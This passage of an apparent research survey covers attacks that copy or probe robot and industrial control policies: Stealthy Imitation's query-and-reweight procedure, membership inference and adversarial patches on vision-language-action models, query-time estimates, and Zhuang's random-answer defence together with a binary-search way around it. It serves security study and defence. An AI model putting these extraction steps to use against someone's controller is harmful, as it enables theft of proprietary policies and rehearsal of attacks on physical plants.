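| Recordings of the victim | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | Sequences of up to 200 actions, plus recordings to imitate | 150 steps |

The small number of observations in the last column is a little misleading, because the side information had already narrowed the choice to a few thousand candidates.

All three attackers know enough about the environment and the reward to train their own controller, so they might not need the victim if they only wanted a controller that does the task. Chen and colleagues estimate that imitation takes about as much effort as training a new policy, plus the effort of identifying the algorithm. The attacker does learn how this particular victim behaves, which a new policy with the same return wouldn't reveal. These attacks are therefore more useful for reconnaissance than for theft. Copying would be more useful for theft if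 training from scratch were much harder than imitation, as it may be for a real plant, but none of the three studies tested such a case.

Few attacks have followed. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes extraction attacks on learned policies as limited. It discusses imitation with DQfD, the attack by Chen and colleagues, and Stealthy Imitation, which works without the environment.

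### Using the copy without a licence

Wang and Luan list several uses for stolen models in general: analysing them offline, adapting them for harmful purposes, preparing further attacks and avoiding the original's usage limits. For controllers, the evidence varies considerably across these uses.

The simplest use is to run the copy instead of paying for the original. The CartPole copies that matched their victims' returns show that this is possible in simulation. Chen and colleagues also tested whether an owner could recognise such a copy by a watermark. The owner trains the policy to give a fixed series of actions in five states that never occur in normal operation, and can later use those states to test a suspected copy. The copies performed as well as the watermarked victims in normal operation but didn't reproduce the series. This makes sense, since recordings of normal operation don't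 contain the five states.

A competitor would usually want to run the copy on a different plant, but none of the three studies tested a copy in a changed environment. A copy also inherits the victim policy's limits. A policy trained for one set of physical conditions can perform worse under others, and the competitor may not be able to retrain it.

### Predicting and rehearsing

An attacker can use a high-fidelity copy to predict what the victim will do next. Sajid and colleagues regard this as the main danger, because the attacker can then plan around the victim's control actions. For example, an attacker who plans to falsify a temperature reading on a distillation column could work out beforehand which false value would make the controller close the steam valve. The experiments by Sajid and colleagues, like the fidelity tests on CartPole, show that a copy can predict the victim's actions,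 but they don't demonstrate an attack that uses those predictions.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can rehearse attacks on a copy, though only in simulation. The attacker can try any number of altered inputs on the copy without alerting the victim's operator, and can calculate gradients that are unavailable from the victim. In the transfer experiments on CartPole and Pong, some of the inputs developed on the copy also changed the victim's actions. However, these experiments counted wrong actions without measuring the lost return, and a controller may recover from an occasional wrong action.

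The more recent *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes how to plan such attacks without querying the victim, a robot controller that has to respect safety limits. The attacker uses recordings of safe behaviour to learn one model of what counts as unsafe and another of how the robot responds to actions. The attacker trains a substitute policy along with these models and uses it to work out how to alter an observation so that the resulting action moves the robot towards a violation. The substitute doesn't have to match the victim everywhere, as long as the altered observations also mislead the victim.

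### Learning about the plant

A policy can also reveal facts about the place where it was trained. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that a simulated robot kept following the same detour after they removed the obstacles. The robot had memorised the map, so someone might be able to reconstruct the map from the robot's actions.

The test used 20 random floor plans of 7 × 7 cells. The robot measured its distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy and knew the reward, the goal's position and some rules about the layout, for example that walls are one cell thick. A genetic algorithm started with random maps, worked out the best policy for each and compared that policy's actions with the victim's. It kept the maps whose policies agreed most with the victim's, combined them, changed them at random and repeated the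 process.

The attack correctly identified 89.55% of the cells as wall or free space when the victim policy returned only its chosen action (about five wrong cells per map), and 95.83% when it returned probabilities (about two wrong cells). Random search already achieved 61% and 69%, respectively, because each cell has only two possible values.

In a second experiment, the attacker had a list of possible environments and wanted to know which one the victim had trained in. Pan and colleagues trained several policies in each environment, recorded how well each policy did in all of them, and trained a classifier to identify the training environment from those results. The attacker then had to run the victim in every environment on the list. For two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the attacker chose among six versions that differed in weight, joint friction or motor strength, and was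 right 81% and 82% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. For a car-racing simulator with five levels of road friction, the attacker was right 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Similar methods might reveal equipment properties that an industrial plant's operator keeps secret, but Pan and colleagues didn't test plant controllers. They assumed a powerful attacker to examine the worst case. They expect policies trained to work in many environments to leak less, because memorising any one environment would help them less.

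These experiments queried the original policy. An attacker with a copy could query it as often as they like without the operator seeing, but the copy may have lost some of the details that reveal the environment. The lost watermarks show that a copy can match the original policy's return without reproducing everything the original learned.

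## Can a policy be copied without access to its environment?

Some policies can be copied without access to their environment, at least in simulation. Zhuang and colleagues developed Stealthy Imitation for an attacker who never sees the plant or robot and has only the actions the policy returns for made-up states. The attacker alternates between copying the policy and revising a guess about which states the policy normally receives. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the copy achieved 97% of the original's return after 5 million queries. On PandaSlide, where an arm slides an object to a target, copies averaged less than 25% even after 50 million. Zhuang's 2026 dissertation reports the same experiments in its chapter on the attack.

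### What the attacker has to work with

The attackers studied by Behzadan and Hsu and Chen and colleagues found out which states matter by watching the victim in its environment. The attacker in Stealthy Imitation can only submit a list of numbers of the right length and read the action that comes back, in which every number lies between −1 and 1. The attacker doesn't know:

- what the readings and the parts of the action mean
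- the range of each reading, or how often each state occurs
- how the plant responds to an action, where a run starts or what earns a reward
- the victim's architecture or training algorithm.

Zhuang and colleagues consider two situations. In the first, an attacker can reach someone else's controller over a network but knows nothing about the equipment behind it. In the second, the attacker could experiment on the equipment but avoids it because that would be slow, expensive or likely to cause damage and attract attention.

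The method also assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current state. If a controller also used past readings, the same query could produce different answers at different times.

The attacker can't measure returns, so it instead minimises the average gap between its copy's actions and the victim's over an estimated state distribution, S_a. This only helps if S_a resembles S_v, the distribution of states the victim actually visits. The attacker has to estimate that resemblance from the victim's answers alone.

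### Difficulty as a clue

Zhuang and colleagues start from a hunch that a policy responds in complicated ways to the states it was trained on and more simply to other states, because training did little to shape its responses there. It should therefore be harder for a copy to imitate the victim on the training states than on others.

The small controller from an earlier section, which took two readings, shows one way this could happen. When the readings were far from zero, its output was nearly always −1 or 1, and a copy could learn that quickly. Extreme inputs may well have a similar effect on the victim networks.

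To test the idea, the researchers created 600 candidate distributions for each of three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. They shifted the centre of each reading by up to four standard deviations from its true value. For each candidate, they queried the victim 100,000 times, trained a copy for one pass through the data and measured its error on held-out answers. They then ranked the candidates by this error and by KL divergence from the real states, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of −1 would mean the rankings were exactly reversed.

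The correlations were −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for HalfCheetah. The copy's error tended to be larger for candidates closer to the victim's real states, which fits the hunch.

However, every candidate had the victim's true spread for each reading, so the test covered only errors in the centre. Spread may be harder to judge this way, because a wide distribution can be difficult to learn from 100,000 examples that are far apart, even if most of them are irrelevant.

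The study's three victims also all control robots in constant motion. A controller that holds a distillation column at its target might hardly move its valves in normal operation, which could make that the easiest part of its behaviour to copy. An attacker who searched for hard-to-copy behaviour would then be looking in the wrong place.

### One round of the attack

The attack combines two opposing searches:

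minimise over π_a, maximise over S_a: the average of L(π_a(s), π_v(s)) for states s drawn from S_a

Here π_v is the victim policy, π_a is the copy and L is the gap between their actions. The attacker trains the copy to reduce the gap, then moves the state distribution towards states where the two policies still differ. Each round has four steps.

**Query.** The attacker draws states from S_a and records the victim's action in each. S_a is a diagonal Gaussian, so each reading in a state is drawn independently from its own bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every reading starts with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The first round uses 100,000 queries. Because a wider region takes more examples to learn, later rounds use 100,000 times the average σ, with a minimum of 100,000.

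**Clone.** The attacker trains the copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning with the Huber loss. The copy keeps what it learned in earlier rounds.

**Discriminate.** The attacker draws new states from the same distribution, records what the copy does in them and trains a second network, D, to tell the copy's pairs of states and actions from the victim's. D outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

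average of −ln D(s, a) over the copy's pairs + average of −ln(1 − D(s, a)) over the victim's pairs

This pushes D towards 1 for the copy's pairs and towards 0 for the victim's. Zhuang and colleagues took the discriminator from GAIL, the method Chen and colleagues used, but their attacker uses it only to choose the next queries.

**Re-estimate.** Each of the victim's pairs receives a weight, w = −ln D(s, a). If D can't tell who produced the pair, its output is about 0.5 and the weight is 0.69. If D recognises the victim, its output is close to 0 and the weight is large. A large weight means that the copy hasn't yet learned to imitate the victim in that state, which the attacker takes as a sign that the state belongs to normal operation. The new mean and variance of each reading are weighted averages:

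μ′ = Σ w·s / Σ w

σ′² = Σ w·(s − μ′)² / Σ w

The following example has one reading and three queried states.

| State s | D's output | Weight w | w·s | w·(s − 1.4)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.152 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.540 |
| Sum | | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.280 |

The new mean is 2.8/2.0 = 1.4, and the new variance is 2.28/2.0 = 1.14, so σ is about 1.07. With equal weights, the mean would have been 0.33 and the variance 1.56. In the next round, about 95% of the queries will fall between −0.7 and 3.5, so the attacker explores states near the one where the copy did worst.

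When a state has several readings, they all share one weight. If the weights are unrelated to a particular reading, its estimate stays roughly the same, apart from chance variation.

### Saturated answers and the final copy

Before training D and again before re-estimating the distribution, the attacker discards the victim's actions of exactly −1 or 1 but keeps the copy's. In regions where the victim always gives extreme actions, D is therefore trained only on the copy's pairs and learns to attribute them to the copy. Similar pairs from the victim then receive a low weight, which usefully moves the estimate away from those regions. Part of what steers the estimate may therefore be the avoidance of extreme actions rather than the difficulty of imitating the victim.

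The last distribution the attacker tries isn't necessarily the best, so in every round the attacker also trains a new network, the distribution evaluator, on a fixed number of the victim's outputs and measures its error on others. The copy from earlier rounds would be a poor test because it has already been trained on nearby regions. The attacker keeps the distribution that gave the evaluator the largest error, following the idea that the right states are the hardest to learn.

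The attacker normally reserves 1 million queries for the end and draws them from the best distribution found. A new copy then trains from scratch on the answers to these queries and those from the round that found the distribution. So even with a budget of 50 million queries, the final copy learns from little more than 1 million answers, and the attacker uses the rest to search for that distribution.

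### Results on simulated robots

Zhuang and colleagues trained the victim policies for Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They scored each copy by its average return over eight episodes. In their main comparison, the KL divergence between the real and estimated states fell by 81% on average. After 50 million queries, the copy's average return was 98% of the victim's for Hopper, 101% for Walker2D and 47% for HalfCheetah.

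The appendix reports results from repeating the attack with five random seeds, which change the networks' starting weights and the states drawn. The table gives the average results and how much they vary across seeds.

| | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in the state | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| KL divergence at the start | 2.68 | 3.87 | 19.55 |
| KL divergence after 50 million queries | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 4.74 ± 2.22 |
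| Return ratio after 2 million queries | 55% ± 34 | 32% ± 26 | 31% ± 7 |
| Return ratio after 5 million queries | 98% ± 1 | 36% ± 23 | 40% ± 8 |
| Return ratio after 10 million queries | 96% ± 1 | 97% ± 1 | 40% ± 3 |
| Return ratio after 50 million queries | 97% ± 2 | 97% ± 6 | 64% ± 12 |

Hopper is the most favourable case for copying. Walker2D needed about twice as many queries for a similar result, and its estimated distribution had hardly improved after 5 million queries. On HalfCheetah, the copy reached 64% of the original policy's return over five seeds, compared with 47% in the main comparison, but the runs varied considerably.

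The published KL divergences must be averages per reading. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation and their means are z standard deviations apart, their KL divergence is z²/2. In the robot-arm tests below, the researchers shifted every reading by three standard deviations and reported a divergence of 4.5, which is 3²/2. The sum over the 25 readings of one arm task would be 112.5.

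On this scale, the final estimate for Hopper is about as wrong as if every centre were off by one standard deviation, or every spread were two and a half times too wide. For HalfCheetah, it is about as wrong as if every centre were off by three standard deviations. A copy can evidently earn a lot of reward without an accurate estimate of the victim's states. After 2 million queries, HalfCheetah's estimate was slightly worse than the initial guess, at 21.4, yet the copy already earned 31% of the victim's return.

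The attack took less than two hours on a single graphics card, while training the victim policies took between 12 hours and two days. But these policies were programs that responded immediately, and a physical controller would take far longer to respond to millions of queries.

### Fixed guesses and data-free extraction

Since no earlier attack was designed for this situation, the researchers compared Stealthy Imitation with two simpler approaches.

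One attack draws all its queries from a fixed normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100. The best of these distributions reached 70% on Hopper after 5 million queries, compared with 97% for Stealthy Imitation, but soon fell below 25%. The distribution with a standard deviation of 1 looked promising on Hopper at 35 million queries but did worse at other budgets. An attacker who can't measure returns couldn't exploit such peaks.

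The other approach adapted DFME, the generator-based attack on image classifiers. The researchers replaced the image-processing layers with ordinary ones. They removed the generator's final tanh in some versions and replaced it in others with batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the outputs by learned amounts. They also multiplied the outputs by 1, 10 or 100. All these versions produced copies with low returns over five seeds.

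DFME and Stealthy Imitation both look for disagreement, but only Stealthy Imitation works. Zhuang and colleagues explain that DFME searches for individual inputs, of which there are endlessly many, whereas Stealthy Imitation evaluates a whole region at a time. The form of its estimate also restricts the search. For Hopper, the attacker adjusts only 22 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of 11 readings, so the queries can't scatter across thousands of unrelated places.

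The comparison is a little unfair to DFME, which Zhuang and colleagues credit with choosing better queries when the attacker knows the input range. The results show that an attacker has to find the range first, but they don't show which method would then make the better copy.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time. When they dropped the discriminator and used the copy's error in each state as the weight, the KL divergence fell less efficiently. When they kept saturated answers, the search was less stable. When the evaluator's training data grew with the spread of the distribution, the attacker chose worse distributions and the copies earned less reward.

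With a fixed number of queries per round, the estimate for Hopper drifted in the wrong direction and the return ratio dropped sharply.

Describing the states more realistically, with a full Gaussian that can represent correlations between readings, led to lower and more variable returns. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of parameters. For Hopper, the attacker would have to estimate 77 numbers instead of 22.

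In another experiment, the researchers skipped the search and gave the attacker a distribution calculated from the victim's real states. Behavioural cloning succeeded even when this distribution was only a diagonal Gaussian. For these robots, an attacker with a leaked description of normal operation would therefore not need the search and could spend every query on training the copy. For this reason, Zhuang and colleagues warn owners against revealing their input distribution.

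In the main experiments, the copy had almost the same architecture as the victim, although the attacker is assumed not to know that architecture. In the tests with other architectures, the search followed a similar course, but the evaluator sometimes failed to select a good distribution for Walker2D.

### The Panda arm

Zhuang and colleagues also attacked three policies for the Franka Emika Panda, a commercial robot arm, which they downloaded from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. These policies were closer to what an attacker might find, since independent contributors had trained them with a different algorithm. In the Reach task, the arm moves its tip to a target. In PickAndPlace, it carries an object to the target, and in Slide, it pushes the object and lets it slide.

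The section on these tests has "real-world" in its title, but the tests used a robot arm simulated in panda-gym, not a physical robot.

Returns ranged from −50 to 0, so the researchers subtracted the floor of −50 before calculating the ratio. The victim in PickAndPlace scored −7, 43 points above the floor. A copy with a ratio of 70% scores roughly −20, about 30 points above the floor. The table gives averages over five seeds, with 1 million or 3 million queries reserved for the final copy.

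| | Reach | PickAndPlace | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in the state | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| Victim's return | −2 | −7 | −12 |
| 10 million queries, 1 million reserved | 100% | 70% | 3% |
| 10 million queries, 3 million reserved | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| 50 million queries, 1 million reserved | 100% | 41% | 21% |
| 50 million queries, 3 million reserved | 100% | 80% | 23% |
| Final KL divergence, 1 million reserved | 2.20 | 2.48 | 1.05 |

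The 21% figure for Slide in the paper's main text is for a budget of 50 million queries. With 10 million, the copies performed at or barely above the floor.

Slide had the most accurate estimate of the three tasks but by far the worst copies, so finding the right states can't have been the main obstacle. This fits the researchers' explanation that the copy learns mostly from the wait after the push. The way the attacker chooses queries probably makes the problem worse. It uses a single bell curve per reading for both the push and the wait, so it can't single out the few combinations of arm and object positions in which the push has to be right. An attacker with access to the environment would see the object stop short and could collect more examples of the push.

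In PickAndPlace, when the attacker reserved 1 million queries, the copies got worse as the budget grew, with the ratio falling from 70% to 41%. The average divergence was 2.48 at both budgets, so the estimate had stopped improving and the difference must have arisen in the final training or in the eight test episodes. Reserving 3 million queries gave better results, but those runs also had a better estimate, with an average divergence of 1.91, so it isn't clear how much the additional training data contributed.

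The starting point also limits what the arm tests can show. For the deliberately worse first guess, the researchers set every mean three true standard deviations from its true value but gave every reading its true spread. A real attacker couldn't construct this guess, because it requires the victim's real states. The tests therefore show that the attack can correct a wrong centre when it begins with the right spread, but not that it can discover the scale of an unfamiliar sensor.

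The walking robots are better evidence on that point, because the attacker began with the standard guess. But Zhuang and colleagues don't know how far off the first guess can be before the attack fails. The largest initial divergence they tried was 19.55, for HalfCheetah, and the divergence for a plant could easily be larger. If a policy receives a pressure reading with a mean of 120,000 pascals and a standard deviation of 1,000, the divergence from the standard guess is about 7 billion for that reading alone.

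The attack would have little chance of getting there. The first 100,000 queries would almost certainly all lie within 5 pascals of zero, and so would the new mean, because it is a weighted average of the queried states. If the victim's answers hardly varied over such a narrow range, they would also give the attacker no direction to search in.

### What the estimate reveals about the sensors

Even if the copy is poor, the attacker still gets an estimated mean and spread for every reading. Zhuang and colleagues point out that these could reveal confidential details, such as the sensor types or how the owner preprocesses the signals, and help a competitor develop a control system. For example, a reading centred on 78 with a spread of 2 might be a temperature in degrees Celsius. If every reading has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, the owner probably rescales them.

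The experiments measured how closely the estimates matched the real states, but nobody tried to identify a sensor from them. The final estimate for Hopper would probably indicate the order of magnitude of a typical reading. The estimate for HalfCheetah would be much less reliable, and an average over all readings doesn't show which ones the attacker got right. An attacker would learn little about a reading that hardly affects the victim's actions, because the weights would barely depend on it.

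If the owner retrains the policy for the same plant and the states in normal operation stay much the same, the attacker can also reuse the estimated state distribution and go straight to the final stage. In the standard setting, this would take about 1 million queries instead of 5 million or more. DFME does not allow this reuse, because its queries depend on the particular networks it was comparing. The researchers' countermeasure, which answers out-of-range queries with random actions, aims to stop the attacker from obtaining the estimate.

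## How far do these results reach real plants and today's robots?

The policies in these experiments ran on the researchers' own computers and immediately returned an action for any state. A controller in a working plant may accept readings only from its own sensors, and each response may move a real valve. An attacker's chances therefore depend on how they reach the controller. An attacker who can copy the model file has no reason to query the controller.

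### Who could query a controller?

Querying makes most sense when the policy runs on someone else's server, where a customer can submit inputs but can't access the file. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that supply private robot policies either as a hosted service or as a sealed package that a partner runs on site. Either way, the partner can run the policy and record its actions but can't see the weights.

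Such a partner may not need to train a copy. They could sell the service under their own name by forwarding every request to the original, which is the main threat Liu and colleagues address. A copy becomes more attractive if the partner wants to stop paying for the service or keep using the policy after the provider cuts off access.

The provider can also limit the rate of queries and charge for them. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues that this could make copying through a service too expensive, and that data from a handful of robots may not be enough to copy a policy trained on vast and varied recordings. Both obstacles are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them. It also proposes a watermark that copying might remove, so its proposal looks stronger if copying is impractical.

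Someone who buys a robot usually has the policy file in the robot's memory. If the manufacturer hasn't encrypted it, copying it is far quicker than training an imitation. If the file is well protected, the buyer may still be able to disconnect the motors and feed made-up states to the controller for weeks without anyone noticing. This is close to what Stealthy Imitation assumes, except that the buyer also owns the environment, so they can switch the robot on, record its normal states and skip the search for the right state distribution.

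An intruder on a network may be able to query a controller without being able to take its file. Many robots use ROS (Robot Operating System), software that passes messages between sensors, programs and motors. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots built around large pretrained models, cites work by DeMarinis and colleagues on ROS robots that anyone can reach over the internet. The central ROS process often had no login, so a stranger could list the robot's sensors and motors, read the data streams and send control messages. The intruder could record states and actions from these streams, and could query the policy if they could also send false sensor readings.

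On a live machine, though, every false reading can cause a physical movement. Someone who fed millions of random states to the controller of a distillation column would probably trip its safety interlocks very early.

A passive listener on the plant network avoids this risk but can't choose which states to observe. *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) simulated an attacker who watches an industrial system under a learned controller. The attacker used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, and then used that estimate to attack the controller. This attacker copies the controller's goal rather than its policy, but has the same access as a passive listener.

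A listener could collect plenty of data, but most of it would show little about how the policy recovers from a disturbance. Recording one state and action every four seconds for 35 days, the length of the Yokkaichi trial, would yield 756,000 pairs, nearly as many as the final copy in Stealthy Imitation was trained on. However, a well-controlled column stays near its target, so most of those pairs would be almost identical.

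The commands on the network may also differ from the policy's output, because the surrounding software can clip, smooth or delay them. Suppose the software sends the motor 80% of the previous command plus 20% of the policy's new action. If the policy's action switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, an attacker listening to the network sees 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49, and might conclude that the policy reacts slowly. To reproduce these smoothed commands, the attacker would have to include past commands in the copy's input.

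Encryption would hide the values from a listener. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which the timing and size of encrypted messages still revealed an industrial robot's movements and workflow. That could help a competitor learn what a factory is doing, but it doesn't supply the values needed to train a copy.

Insiders have the least need to query a policy in order to copy it. An engineer who works on the controller can often get the policy file, the simulator and the training records. An operator may be able to run the policy but not have permission to copy the file. However, the operator would probably know the normal range of every reading, and so could start from a good estimate of the state distribution.

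For many intruders, taking control of the robot will matter more than copying its policy. The Swedish research institute RISE examined AI models for robot control in its CyRA project on the cyber risks of AI. In a blog post about the project, Eklund names remote hacking, false sensor data and denial-of-service attacks as the threats to connected robots. He reports no work on extraction.

### How long would the queries take?

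Stealthy Imitation's query budgets range from about 1 million, for an attacker who already knows the state distribution, to 50 million. The table shows how long these queries take at different query rates.

| Rate of queries | 1 million | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |
| 100 per second | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 5.8 days |
| 10 per second | 28 hours | 12 days | 58 days |
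| One every four seconds | 46 days | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| One every five minutes | 9.5 years | 95 years | 475 years |

A slow process protects its controller only while the attacker has to query the live controller. A policy that adjusts a cooling system every five minutes can calculate each adjustment in less time than that. If the attacker can run the same policy on a test bench, or through a service that returns 1,000 answers per second, collecting the same number of answers takes less than three hours instead of 95 years.

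Fast machines have less of this protection. A robot controller that acts 100 times per second would process 10 million queries in 28 hours at its normal speed. The motors would have to be off, because a walking robot that receives random sensor readings will soon fall over.

An attacker can also divide the work among ten identical robots, or ten accounts with the same service, which would cut the time by a factor of ten. For a hosted policy, the price could then matter more than the time. At a tenth of a cent per query, 10 million queries would cost $10,000. That is far more than the $30 Orekondy and colleagues spent copying an image-analysis service, but possibly much less than the cost of developing an industrial policy.

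These budgets come from simulated robots with 11 to 25 readings. A policy for a column with five readings might need far fewer queries, if the search could find the range of each reading.

### Robots that take images and instructions

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) defines the input at time t as

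o_t = [I_t¹, …, I_tⁿ, l_t, q_t]

where the I's are images from n cameras, l_t is the instruction and q_t describes the robot's own position, such as its joint angles. The output is a single action or an action chunk, [a_t, …, a_{t+h−1}], which is a plan for the next h steps. Developers usually train these models on recorded demonstrations, so the victim policy is itself largely a product of imitation.

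Some of the difficulties that Zhuang and colleagues faced are smaller here, because any photograph is a valid image. The joint angles still have to be realistic and match the picture, but public recordings can supply suitable combinations. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes Open X-Embodiment, a collection of real recordings from many institutions and types of robot. An attacker could use such recordings as queries instead of inventing states.

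The attacker may also be able to start from the model the victim was built on. According to the watermark study by Liu and colleagues, commercial policies are usually private versions of more general models, adapted with the company's own demonstrations and customer data. Developers often publish the weights of their research models. If the attacker can identify and download the victim's base model, the copy only has to learn what the company added. That should take far fewer queries than training from scratch, which the attackers of Hopper and the Panda arm had to do, but how many fewer is unknown.

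An attacker who wants to mislead the victim can use a public model instead of a copy. Behzadan and Hsu used a copy, but *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses the public model OpenVLA. The researchers optimised image patches on OpenVLA and tested them on other robot models, including π0, which has a different design. The attacker does not need to query the victim while developing the patch, but the patch may work less well when the two models differ a lot.

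The range of tasks a VLA can perform makes the whole model harder to copy. A query about a cup may reveal little about how the robot folds a towel, so a thief would need suitable scenes and instructions for every task. A thief who wants only one task can ignore the others.

Some policies also use earlier observations, which Stealthy Imitation doesn't account for. The attacker would have to submit a believable sequence of images, each following from the previous one and from the robot's last movement.

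Many VLAs also generate their actions from random noise, so the same query can return different movements. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A copy trained to minimise the average gap between its movements and the robot's would steer down the middle and hit the obstacle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists this averaging of different strategies as a separate source of error in imitation. The attacker can avoid it by training a copy that also generates its actions from noise, but may have to repeat queries to see the robot's different movements.

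Action chunks could make copying harder or easier. A chunk of ten steps for an arm with seven control channels contains 70 numbers, so each query returns more information than a single action would. But the copy has to predict movements for moments it hasn't seen yet. Simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that chunks may also limit the errors that build up in a copy.

Better cameras don't eliminate those errors. *Physical AI* gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to images that weren't in the training data.

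A VLA may well be an easier target than an unfamiliar plant for a thief who wants one task and has the right base model. This is much less clear if the thief wants everything the model can do.

### What researchers have shown on these models

Researchers have already attacked VLAs using the kind of access that extraction would need. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker can submit images and instructions and sees only the predicted actions. The attacker wants a natural-looking picture that makes the robot perform a chosen movement. They start with an ordinary picture, create variations of it, paste these into several scenes and query the VLA with the results. They then adjust the picture towards the variations that brought the robot's actions closest to the chosen movement.

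These pictures had an average success rate of 86% on OpenVLA in the simulated arm tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. The rate was 39.5% with an ordinary picture and 23.5% with no picture, so the attack itself accounts for only part of the 86%. Printed pictures also influenced a real Franka arm.

This attack probably needs far fewer queries than copying the policy would. It takes 200 steps, and each step uses one query for every combination of variation and scene. With ten variations and ten scenes, the total would be 20,000 queries. A saboteur with query access may therefore have no reason to steal the policy first.

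A model's actions can also reveal which recordings a developer used for training. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0-FAST on half of the LIBERO recordings and kept the other half for comparison. Their attacker gives the model the image and instruction from one moment of a recording and compares the model's action with the recorded one. A small gap suggests that the recording was part of the training data.

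Peng and colleagues measured the attack's success by AUC, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack averaged 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-FAST. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of the unused examples, the attack identified 70% of OpenVLA's training examples. With complete recordings, the attacker didn't need the recorded actions. OpenVLA moved more smoothly on recordings it had trained on, and this difference alone gave an AUC of 0.999.

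The setting favoured the attacker, who already had the recordings in question. The models were also trained on a small dataset, which encourages memorisation, although Peng and colleagues say small datasets are common for VLAs. Membership inference doesn't produce a working policy, but it might help a thief choose queries, because unusually smooth movement could indicate that a scene resembles the training data. The study didn't test this.

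There is much less evidence on extraction itself. The closest experiment is in the watermark study by Liu and colleagues, who trained new "student" policies on the outputs of two robot models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA. They were testing whether their watermark would carry over to the students (it didn't), not how many queries a thief would need or how good the copy could be.

Recent surveys also suggest that few researchers have worked on this. Gong and colleagues' review, updated in June 2026, discusses three privacy risks that arise from the model itself, and extraction is not among them. The three are membership inference, leakage of a user's preferences through a personalised robot's behaviour, and identification of individuals from a model's internal data. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 attack records up to 15 August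 2026, of which at most three concern copying a policy. They point out that such counts measure researchers' attention, not how likely an attack is in practice.

Several attacks in that collection ran on real robots, so physical tests are feasible. But the policy theft experiments by Behzadan and Hsu, Chen and colleagues, Sajid and colleagues, and Zhuang and colleagues do not show a stolen policy controlling a physical robot or plant, or document a theft outside the laboratory.

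Research papers are a poor record of industrial theft, however, and owners might struggle to prove that their policy had been stolen. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that different policies can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task. If a competitor's robot picks up a cup in the same way as the owner's, the competitor may have copied the policy, or may have trained a separate one that learned the same sensible method.

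## Which defences work, and what do they cost a physical system?

Zhuang's defence against Stealthy Imitation answers any query outside the controller's valid range with a random action. In simulation, this reduced the copied policies' returns to almost nothing. But on a live plant, a broken sensor can also send readings outside that range, and a random action could then be dangerous. Other defences slightly alter valid answers, hide a mark in the policy's behaviour or restrict who can send queries, but each has no effect on some attackers.

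### Random answers outside the valid range

Zhuang's defence relies on the owner knowing the valid range of every reading, which the attacker has to estimate. It stores the smallest and largest values that occurred in training. A query within these limits receives the policy's usual action, and any other query receives a random action drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The table shows the results after 50 million queries.

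| | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return ratio without the defence | 98% | 101% | 47% |
| Return ratio with the defence | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| Change in KL divergence without the defence | −83% | −83% | −75% |
| Change in KL divergence with the defence | +6% | +7% | +9% |

With the defence, the attacker's estimate of the victim's states ended up slightly worse than the initial guess, probably because the attack searches for states in which the copy can't yet imitate the victim. The defence returns random actions for states outside the valid range. No copy can predict these actions, so those states are now the hardest to imitate, and the search moves towards them.

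Even a fairly good guess gets many random answers. If each of 17 readings independently has a 90% chance of falling within its limits, all 17 will do so in only 17% of queries.

These results are for the original attack, and a small change to it might defeat the defence. The victims in these tests always return the same action for the same state, so an attacker who sends a query twice and gets two different answers knows the query was invalid. Once the attacker has found one valid state, they can vary one reading at a time and find its limits by binary search. Twenty steps narrow the range for each limit by a factor of about a million. Finding both limits for 17 readings, with two queries per step, takes 1,360 queries.

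The owner could calculate the "random" action from the query and a secret key, so that a repeated query gets the same answer. But the attacker could then compare the answers to two nearly identical queries, which would usually be similar if they came from a real policy. To pass that test, the owner would need a decoy policy whose actions are wrong but change smoothly with the query.

The defence does not stop an attacker who already knows the range, such as a plant operator or the robot's buyer. It also does not stop attackers who only watch the controller at work, as in Chen and colleagues' attack, because they never send an invalid query.

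### When the plant leaves its range

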